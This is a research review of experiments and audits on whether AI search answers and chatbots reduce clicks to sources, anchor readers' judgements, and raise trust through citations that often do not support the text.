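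The AI answer reduced the share of searches followed by a click on the ordinary list by 21 percentage points. Clicks on the articles cited in the answer offset 14 of those points, and the share of searches followed by another search rose by 11 points. Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles overall. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups, so the answer did not make people stop sooner here, although Pew's raw figures might suggest that it would.

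These readers had already chosen to visit a newspaper and search its archive, so they probably wanted articles more than a typical Google user does. Everything they could open also came from the same publisher, so a reader could discover that the AI had misreported an article but would be less likely to discover that the article itself was wrong. Still, the experiment shows that people can make substantial use of citations even when they click on far fewer ordinary results, though this evidently does not happen on Google.

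### Google's reply

Google says that the clicks lost to its AI features are mostly of little value. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the user does not quickly go back to the results. The post contains no figures for either claim. In a later interview, covered in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves. Search Engine Journal reports that Google has released no data to support this.

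Total clicks to websites can stay stable while clicks per search fall if people search more, and Reid says they do. Agarwal and Sen found no clear change in the number of searches over two weeks. On searches that would normally trigger an Overview, people on ordinary Google made about 16 outside clicks in total, compared with about 23.5 for people without Overviews. These totals include clicks from any extra searches. A two-week experiment can't rule out a more gradual increase in how much people use Google, so total clicks may still be stable, but outsiders can't test this without Google's data.

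The claim about quality is easier to test. If Overviews mainly removed short, useless visits, people without Overviews should make more of them. In their revised paper, Agarwal and Sen found no sign that they did. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds with no further activity. The groups also did not clearly differ in how long they spent on the websites.

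Without Overviews, people made 0.62 outside clicks per search, including about 0.11 that led to visits of under ten seconds. Overviews reduced outside clicks by 0.25 per search. Even if they had prevented all of those short visits, more than half of the lost clicks would still have led to longer visits.

Google's definition of quality is also a poor way to measure checking. Someone who doubts a date in an Overview might open a museum's page, find the date in eight seconds and go back. Google would class that visit as a bounce, even though the reader successfully checked the date.

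### AI Mode and chat assistants

Conversational systems send people to websites even less often, although the comparisons are weaker. In Agarwal and Sen's third group, people made 0.36 outside clicks per AI Mode conversation, and 70% of conversations led to no outside website. Across all ordinary Google searches, people made 0.52 outside clicks per search, and 60% of searches led to no outside website. Agarwal and Sen counted each conversation as one search, however many follow-up questions it contained, which tends to make AI Mode's click rate look higher than if they had counted each question separately.

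Many people in this group left early, though, and some installed other extensions to get back to plain links. Because people left this group faster than the others, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. The people who stayed probably minded AI Mode less than those who left, yet even they rated both their satisfaction and the quality of information at 2.9 out of 5. They also had to use it for everything, including finding a shop's website. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat these results as exploratory.

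Shi and colleagues reconstructed 409,133 ChatGPT sessions from the same desktop records they used for Google. Users followed a link to an outside website in only 5.4% of sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it. The monthly rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7% as OpenAI gave more users access to web search. When they compared the two services within the same household and week, the gap was still 29 percentage points.

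Many of those sessions probably had no links to click, because people also use ChatGPT for tasks like drafting emails and fixing code, and many of its replies during this period involved no web search. The rate was 13.6% when the household was mostly browsing sites for software developers around the same time and 12.9% when it was mostly browsing academic sites, but much lower when it was browsing general reference sites. People may follow links more when their work depends on the details, or ChatGPT may offer more useful links for that kind of work.

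Counting clicks from the chat window also leaves out people who check an answer with a separate search, as people did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Shi and colleagues found that among 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, use of ordinary search engines rose during the first four weeks, then fell. After 20 to 30 weeks, it was down by about 39% of its earlier average. The early rise might include people checking ChatGPT's answers, but it might also come from a new job or project that made them use both. Because search use later fell, most households probably did not form a lasting habit of checking ChatGPT through a search engine.

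Even people who have a reason to check an answer make little use of its links. Ouyang and Narechania asked students to judge accuracy, and the students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. They did so even on Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

### What people say they do

Surveys give more favorable results, but one figure from 2026 is easy to misread. Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) discusses the institute's yearly survey of news audiences. Across 27 countries and territories, about 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the survey's authors, explained that the chatbot figure is low largely because few people use chatbots for news; about 10% had done so in the past week.

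PPC Land reported the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which makes them seem far less likely to open sources than they say they are. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette, with a range from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The two figures are consistent, because 42% of the 10% who use chatbots for news is about 4% of everyone surveyed.

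The 42% is much higher than the 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions in the browsing records, but the two figures measure different things. News readers are a keen minority asking about current events, while the records cover every kind of task. People also tend to overstate behaviour that sounds responsible, as Ross Arguedas pointed out, and may not remember what they clicked.

According to PPC Land, chatbot users who click through say they do so mainly to verify information or to learn about the publication, while people who click from search engines or social media mostly want to learn more about the story. These reasons are self-reported, but they suggest that a click from a chatbot, though rarer, may be more likely to be a check than a click from a results page.

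### Lost clicks and lost checking

People who open a page after a search without an Overview have no AI answer to check and are usually looking for the answer itself. The drop in clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment therefore measures lost reading of sources, which isn't the same as a fall in checking. The lost reading still matters because a full page can show who wrote something, when, and with what caveats, and a summary may leave all of that out. Any checks that involved opening a page from the results were among the 28 searches in 100 that still led to a website when an Overview appeared, but the browsing records don't show why people made those visits.

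A search without a click is just as ambiguous. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed search sessions, including video recordings, and decided whether each search had succeeded. They rated 53.2% of 1,895 searches without a click as successful and 6.5% of 5,009 searches with a click as unsuccessful. The team deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these shares don't describe everyday searching, but they do show that a search without a click isn't necessarily a failure. However, the judges worked from visible behaviour, so they could easily have rated a search as successful when the person had read a false answer, believed it and stopped.

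Clicks would be better evidence of checking if people opened more pages when the answer was wrong. Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen graded the Overviews for accuracy, so their data can't show whether this happens. The little evidence from elsewhere suggests it doesn't. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, wrong answers prompted no extra searching. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives click rates for AI-written reports for scientists, which another AI model graded. Readers clicked 5.5% of the time on reports with a high grade and 3.8% of the time on those with a low one. The researchers treat clicks as a sign that a report was useful, and the clicks in their data do seem to reflect interest more than doubt.

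As a rough estimate, suppose that 9% of Google's AI Overviews are wrong, as in Oumi's test with hard factual questions, and that people open a website after 28% of Overviews, whether or not the Overview is right. Out of 100 Overviews, nine would be wrong, and people would open a website after two or three of those. For the other six or seven, they could catch the mistake only from the extracts on the results page, what they already knew or a later search.

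## Seeing the AI answer before or after other evidence

The first information people see tends to pull their later judgements towards it, an effect called anchoring. An AI answer at the top of a page could therefore keep some influence over readers even after they look at other evidence. It could also change how they interpret that evidence. For example, someone who has just read that raw milk prevents allergies may take an inconclusive study as support. Readers could also stop searching once they have the AI answer and never see other evidence.

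An AI answer affects checking most when it leads people to stop searching. In browsing data from Chapekis and colleagues, people ended their sessions more often on pages with an AI Overview, though the data can't show that the Overview was the reason. Experiments provide better evidence that AI advice makes people feel they have finished. People who admit they don't know an answer still have a reason to look further, but in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with AI advice seldom admitted this.

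People don't always read a results page in the order it is laid out. Someone can skip an AI Overview at the top, read three links and then come back to it, or notice an AI answer box halfway down before anything else. Researchers can control the reading order by revealing one source at a time, but then everyone sees all the evidence, which rarely happens on a real results page.

### Position on a results page

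In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an AI summary's position on the page with 2,004 US adults. Each person browsed a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Four-fifths of participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summary from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, so it gave a one-sided selection of facts already in the results.

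Participants then rated their attitudes on six-point scales. Compared with a page without a summary, a summary of benefits raised attitudes by 0.38 points and a summary of harms lowered them by 0.40. Summaries also shifted what people intended to do and which policies they supported. These shifts came mostly from the summaries of harms, which moved both measures by about a third of a point.

Position had a smaller effect. A summary of harms lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more when it was at the top than when it was in the middle (p = 0.03). A summary of benefits raised them by 0.15 points more at the top, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.16). Overall, position explained about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes left over by the other factors (partial eta squared = .004). It had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. The difference between the two kinds of summary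 could easily be chance (p = 0.46), so the results don't show that position matters only for summaries of harms.

Moving a summary down the page weakens its influence but probably doesn't remove it. If the overall shifts are the average of the two positions, a summary of harms moved attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle, and a summary of benefits moved them by about 0.45 and 0.30. Participants found the summary no more useful or trustworthy at the top, so a company that tested placement by asking users about trust would miss the effect.

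The links on these pages did not work, so the experiment can't show whether position affects checking. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top, but Google had chosen where to put them. Xu, Dash and colleagues found that people spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one. Since the summary added text, some people may have read less of the results, but the researchers did not record what people read.

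### An AI summary before or after customer reviews

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, varied the order in which people saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews. They asked 278 US adults to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the product's title, picture and description from Amazon. Half then saw the summary followed by the reviews, and the rest saw the reviews first. After each of the three stages, participants rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, on five-point scales.

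The researchers rewrote Amazon's summaries so that each product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features. The reviews were also either all positive or all negative. Each participant saw all four combinations, one per product, so the summary and the reviews agreed for two products and conflicted for the other two.

On average, a summary shown after the reviews moved attitudes by 0.39 points in its own direction. One shown before the reviews moved them by 0.89 points. The effect on willingness to buy was similar, at 0.38 and 0.82 points. The study's regression also gives separate estimates for positive and negative summaries, for someone with an average rating beforehand:

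| Shift in attitude towards the summary | Summary after the reviews | Summary before the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 0.62 | 1.48 |
| Positive summary | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Most of the order effect came from negative summaries. Sellers write product descriptions to attract buyers, so ratings may often have started high, with more room to fall than to rise.

Reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. They could change an opinion people had formed from the summary, but the summary had much less effect on people who had already read the reviews. When the two conflicted, the reviews' influence grew by 0.67 points and the summary's by only 0.08. The researchers had not planned to compare how order affected each source, so that comparison is exploratory.

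Anchoring may be only part of the explanation. The reviews may also have been more persuasive than the summary because they contained details and came from people who had bought the product. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Repetition is a weaker explanation. A summary that repeats what people have just read gives them little reason to change their rating, but reviews that repeated a summary would have the same problem, and they kept their influence.

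The analysis also measures how far ratings moved when each source appeared, rather than whether the final ratings depended on the order. Someone put off by a negative summary may change their mind after reading good reviews, so seeing the summary first may do little lasting harm to people who read the reviews. The greater risk is to people who stop at the summary, which participants in this experiment could not do.

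Participants also underestimated the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. The opposite happened in about 5% of cases. Helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence, since people can be swayed by something they found unhelpful and regret it. Still, telling people to be sceptical of AI may not help much if they already think they are ignoring it.

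Conflict between the sources made people want more evidence. About 89% said they had enough information when the summary and reviews agreed, compared with 81% when the sources conflicted. Some people who had seen only good reviews asked for bad ones, and some who had seen only bad reviews asked for good ones. The experiment gave them no way to look for more evidence, so it is unclear how many would have done so.

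### Asking for a judgement before showing the answer

A more direct way to prevent anchoring is to make people think before they see the answer. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or must consider another diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. Interface designers usually try to remove delays, but some now add small ones on purpose, which *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) calls "positive friction".

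Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs in an experiment that predates ChatGPT. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the photographs. In one design, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

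When the AI had missed the ingredient, people using these designs followed its choice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. However, people without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same photographs, so wrong advice still reduced accuracy considerably.

Across all the photographs, people picked the correct ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs, 56% with immediate suggestions and 42% without AI. The forcing designs barely improved on immediate suggestions overall, probably because people used correct advice less. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with immediate suggestions. Whether the forcing designs are worthwhile depends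 on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. The people who most liked or trusted the AI tended to do worse when it was wrong, so choosing the most popular design could make errors harder to catch. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference among the button, the wait and answering first.

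They also tested whether the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its best replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, though that increase could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient itself, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest, so the designs helped the second group too.

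A button that reveals the AI's answer can help only if people sometimes leave it alone or think before pressing it. In the first experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could choose whether to consult the AI still hardly ever declined to answer. Making the AI's answer optional may therefore not be enough to make people cautious.

#### When professionals answer first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease, were present. Eleven saw the AI's judgements from the start. The other eight recorded their own judgements first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers.

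When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who had answered before seeing its flags agreed with it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags immediately. The gap was larger for findings that did not need urgent care (65% and 76%) and almost disappeared for critical ones (65% and 67%). Perhaps the radiologists examined possible emergencies carefully whatever the AI had flagged.

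Answering first had mixed effects on accuracy. On findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone scored 94%. With so few participants, these differences are only suggestive.

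The radiologists who answered first revised only 5% of the judgements that differed from the AI's, which suggests that they had anchored on their own answers. They found the AI useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% for those who saw its answer immediately. They also felt that it sped up their work less, although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. A company might therefore find that having staff answer first adds little time but makes them less willing to use the tool.

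Answering first doesn't always protect people from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first independently and later with an AI's estimate. The researchers calculated how far each person had moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate)

The scale measures how far people moved toward the AI's estimate, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Someone who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% scores 0.5. The average was 0.51, and people moved further toward the AI's estimate under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two reasonable estimates is often better than either. People can also compromise on a percentage, whereas the radiologists had to say whether a finding was present or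 absent.

### Slowing people down only when they trust too much

Delays slow people down even when the AI is right. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried using them only when people's trust was very high or very low. Non-experts answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed written cases. On each of 30 problems, people chose an answer, saw the AI's choice and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

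Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis over their own. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% for doctors with lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% for other doctors.

In one experiment with the science questions, people whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. People whose trust was below 5 saw, for ten seconds before the answer appeared, a message that the AI was thinking. This did not help them. The first delay gave people time to consider the answer, while the second was meant to make them take the AI more seriously, so the results don't show that pausing after an answer is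 generally better.

The researchers also tried explanations. When people's trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. With a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, this reduced overreliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4% and underreliance at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4%. In related experiments, explanations worked less well when people saw them on every question, perhaps because people stopped reading them carefully. People had to wait 15 seconds when they saw supporting reasons, so the extra time may account for some of the benefit of those reasons.

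These results come from 20 or 30 people per version, and LLaMA-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024. The method would also be hard to use in a search engine, because participants told the researchers how much they trusted the AI and learned after every question whether it had been right. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's past answers and results, their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings people gave. A search engine would have even less information, since it seldom receives feedback on whether an answer misled someone.

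### Whether people consult more evidence

People in the meal and science experiments could make better decisions by thinking harder about what was already on the screen. The researchers did not measure whether participants consulted other sources. The X-ray study came closer to measuring this, because the radiologists could mark findings on which they would ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Answering before seeing the AI's judgements seemed to reduce checking, as measured by how often radiologists wanted a second opinion. When they saw something the AI had not flagged, those who had answered first wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's judgements immediately. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. Radiologists who had already committed to an answer may have treated the AI's disagreement as less important. The estimates are imprecise,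 and no one actually had to consult a colleague, but the results show that a design can reduce agreement with the AI without making people look for more evidence.

An experiment with source documents gives more encouraging results. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city council members. In the scenario, a company that had contaminated the local water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying quality, including a government brochure, a newspaper report and a campaign pamphlet, and had to write an essay explaining whether to accept the offer.

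The researchers gave people either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors such as invented facts.

| Chatbot available | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
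|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people did better if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it near the end. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, and people did better if they got it near the end. The reversal was statistically clear, but the differences between the four 30-minute groups could be due to chance. Whether it helps to make people wait for an AI answer may therefore depend on how much time they have to work.

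People with 30 minutes and constant access to the chatbot opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people without it. Those who got the chatbot late also consulted more documents than those who had it early or throughout. Zhi and colleagues report these averages without a significance test, but they assigned people to the groups at random. People with constant access also remembered less of what they read in the documents than people without a chatbot, and were worse at judging how trustworthy the documents were (34% correct, compared with 44%).

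Getting the chatbot late also seems to have made some people reconsider. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got it late wrote about as many arguments as those without it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of the 48 people in the late group had written only arguments against the company's offer before using the chatbot. Afterwards, they added an average of about two arguments in favour that also appeared in its replies. However, people in the group most often described using the chatbot to reassure themselves about arguments they had already made.

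In testing, the researchers found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting the documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading more of them helps people catch AI errors. The documents also all appeared beside the chatbot on the screen, which made them much easier to consult than outside websites.

*Can You Tell Me?* randomly assigned 261 people to one of three search pages with working links. One page had only the links, another had a deliberately wrong AI Overview on top, and the third had both the Overview and a chatbot. The chatbot asked people how they would judge a source and encouraged them to compare several, but it would not answer the health question.

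| Page | Opened at least one result | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 85.2% | 65.9% |
| Wrong Overview | 64.2% | 43.2% |
| Wrong Overview and questioning chatbot | 42.4% | 52.2% |

People who saw the Overview opened fewer results, even though the answer was wrong. Adding the chatbot reduced the share further. The questions may have raised accuracy a little, but the study found no reliable improvement.

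Of the people who opened a result, 62% answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Opening pages may not have caused the difference, because people who were shown only links opened more results and also had no false Overview to mislead them.

Almost everyone in the chatbot group used the chatbot, usually before searching, and conversations averaged about three minutes. Some people said it made them think, while others found its questions tedious and kept asking for an answer. The researchers had planned for the whole study to take seven minutes, so the conversation probably took time that people could have spent reading the sources the chatbot encouraged them to compare.

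## Whether citations make people check or simply trust

A citation makes an AI answer quicker to check, but it also signals that the answer rests on evidence, so people may check it less.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) explain how citations affect trust using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair. On this view, a citation can reassure people simply because they could check it, even if they never do.

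### The same answers with and without citations

Li and Aral (2025) ran the largest experiment on this question, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They had 4,927 US adults read answers to nine questions in March and April 2024, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. They took the text from Google's AI Overviews and varied only its presentation across six randomly assigned groups of about 800 people.

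One group saw the plain AI answer. Another saw the same text as an ordinary search result, with a statement that AI had not written it. A third saw the AI answer with clickable citations. The uncertainty highlighting group saw statements highlighted in green if Google had found similar content elsewhere, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. The social feedback group saw a made-up percentage, invented by Li and Aral, of users who had found such information helpful. The last group first read an explanation of how AI Overviews work, including their strengths and limits.

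After each answer, people rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was on seven-point scales. The trust score is the average of these ratings, with the bias rating reversed. People also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table shows each group's difference from the plain AI answer. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

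| Version | Trust | Willingness to share | Clicks per page | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.33 | +5.9 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.41 | −5.1 |
| Social feedback | +0.02* | +0.02* | −0.43 | −1.7* |
| Explanation | −0.01* | +0.01* | −0.44 | −1.3* |
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04* | +0.14 | −0.57 | −2.5 |

Citations raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The main analysis overstates the certainty of this result because it treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral ran a second test that reshuffled people among the groups to see how often chance would produce a gap this large. The p-value for the effect of citations on trust rose from below 0.001 to 0.03. They did not report this test for clicks and time, so those differences may also be less certain than they appear.

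The click figures count every click on the page, including clicks to rate the answer, and a typical page took about 8.5 clicks and 51 seconds. Even if every extra click in the citation group opened a source, people would have opened one source for every three answers. The groups without citations also differed from each other by up to 0.57 clicks, although they had no sources to open. For the same reason, the lower count with uncertainty highlighting doesn't mean that people opened fewer sources. Still, the citation group clicked more than any other, so some people probably followed the links.

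The six extra seconds are enough to glance at a list of sources but seldom enough to open a page and find the relevant passage. People with citations spent most of the extra time on the first three answers, and after that they behaved much like people without citations.

#### Whether people noticed bad citations

Li and Aral also replaced one citation with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page on three of seven questions, chosen at random for each person. Trust changed by −0.02 points (95% interval roughly −0.05 to +0.01), and clicks and time spent did not clearly change either. People spent longest on the first answer they saw, but a bad citation had no detectable effect on trust there either.

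This was a mild test because the answer's text stayed the same and the other citations still worked, so someone who opened a different link would have found nothing wrong. One of Google's answers was unintentionally a harsher test. Asked about government policies to fight inflation, it included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison between good and bad citations because its source was already bad, but it was one of only three answers for which citations clearly raised trust.

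Citations raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. These groups may have fewer other ways to judge an answer and so rely more on its appearance.

#### The other conditions

Uncertainty highlighting reduced trust most when people saw only orange. Their trust was 0.34 points lower than when people saw both colours, and they spent 2.7 seconds less on the page, so distrust did not make them look longer. They may have dismissed the answer, or the highlighting may have quickly shown them which parts to doubt.

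Social feedback had a small effect on average, but the effect depended on the displayed share of users who had found the information helpful. Trust was 0.21 points lower when that share was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. The explanation had no overall effect, but it made people with less education and people who had never used generative AI more willing to share the answers.

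Li and Aral suggest that people who trust AI more examine its answers less critically. In their data, each extra point of trust was associated with 1.1 fewer seconds on the page and 0.11 more clicks. But trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in either, so it predicts almost nothing about how carefully someone will read.

### Relevant and random citations

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 participants each ask a website ten questions of their own. The website returned ChatGPT answers of up to three sentences, with no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address. Some participants got addresses that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got random addresses left over from earlier participants' questions.

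Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so most of the increase in trust seems to have come from the first citation.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random removed 0.27 of that, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. Judging by the group sizes, the margin of error on that gain is at least 0.2.

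The lower trust in answers with random citations is puzzling because people could not tell that an address was random without hovering over it, and they hovered on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. For those checks alone to lower average trust by 0.27 points, they would have had to lower trust in the checked answers by an average of almost three points. Yet trust still averaged 7.55 for the answers whose random citations people checked. The participants who got random citations may simply have been less trusting. Li and Aral's comparison is more reliable on this point because the same people saw both good and bad citations.

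Showing more citations led more people to hover over them. Of the 96 people who saw one citation per answer, 24 hovered at least once, compared with 59 of the 101 who saw five. This is a rare case of a design that increased a sign of checking without increasing trust. But five citation numbers in a row take up more of the screen than one, so the cursor is more likely to cross them by accident.

### Whether checking lowers trust

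People who hovered over citations gave the answers lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, which suggests that checking caused the distrust. But people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, as Baier's idea predicts. A hard question could also produce the same pattern by making the answer less convincing and the reader more curious.

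Doubt more likely led people to check than checking led them to doubt. Hovering over a citation showed only a web address, which can reveal that a source is irrelevant but not that a statement is false. If checking had exposed faults, people should also have trusted the answers to later questions less, especially if they had found a random address. Ding and colleagues looked for such a drop and found none. Yazan and colleagues also found that people with little trust in chatbots checked more, though that study too measured trust afterwards. An experiment that told randomly chosen people to open the sources could show whether checking lowers trust.

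If doubt does lead people to check, the reassurance from a citation matters more than its small effect on average trust suggests. It could remove enough doubt to stop an undecided reader from checking. Neither experiment can show how often this happens, because neither asked people to find false statements or recorded searches outside the page.

### How often citations support the text

This reassurance can do harm because citations do not always support the text beside them. In an early audit of four AI search engines, published in 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes these results.

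Three audits from 2026 cover newer systems. Xu and colleagues tested AI Overviews on trending queries. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested them on 3,611 health questions in September. *OpenBioRQ* tested AI agents that research open questions in biology and medicine.

| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Four AI search engines, 2023 | 74.5% of citations supported their sentence; citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences |
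| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews on trending queries, spring 2026 | Cited pages supported 89.0% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews on health questions, September 2026 | Cited pages supported about 57% of cited statements |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Biomedical research agents, 2026 | 37.4% of real citations supported the claim, 46.7% partly did and 15.9% led to the wrong paper |

The two results for AI Overviews differ widely. Topic alone doesn't explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues found 95% support on health queries, though they had only 74 health Overviews. They used trending queries, which are mostly short, whereas the questions Agnoli and colleagues took from a medical test for chatbots had a median length of 31 words. Xu and colleagues also split answers into small claims and accepted support from any page the Overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues looked for support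 in the pages attached to the particular statement, which is closer to what a reader would do.

Agnoli and colleagues also relied on a checking model that was stricter than people. It found support for 47% of statements, and they raised the estimate to 57% (95% interval 45% to 69%) after comparing the model's results with human judgements on 100 statements. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited said this.

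Most of the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found were missing from the cited pages, not contradicted by them. Of all the claims tested, 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed. Some of the missing claims may have been in social media posts and videos, which the researchers did not read. If every claim rated unsupported in an Overview that cited such material was actually supported, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Xu and colleagues also found that Overviews with more credible sources were not much more faithful to them, so readers can't safely assume that a respected source supports the claim citing it.

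#### Supported and true

Text can match its cited source and still be false, since the source can be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues had an AI model grade the Overviews against criteria that doctors had written. The scores for accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well citations supported the text. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

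Unsupported statements may still be less likely to be true than supported ones. Of the points that Overviews lost on accuracy, 89% were for leaving something out, and checking whether the remaining statements are supported can't reveal an omission. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a study of chat systems, compared individual claims and found that those without support in any page the system had retrieved were less factual.

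### Whether people prefer more citations

On Search Arena, a public website, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI systems and vote for the better one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from March to May 2025. Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209, so an answer one standard unit ahead in citations would get about 55% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer.

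An AI model then checked the citations in about 800 conversations. The number of citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.285 and the number of irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.273, so irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning votes as supporting ones. This doesn't prove that the citations caused the wins, because answers with many citations may have been better in other ways, and voters also preferred longer answers. But if voters had been opening the sources, irrelevant citations should have counted against an answer.

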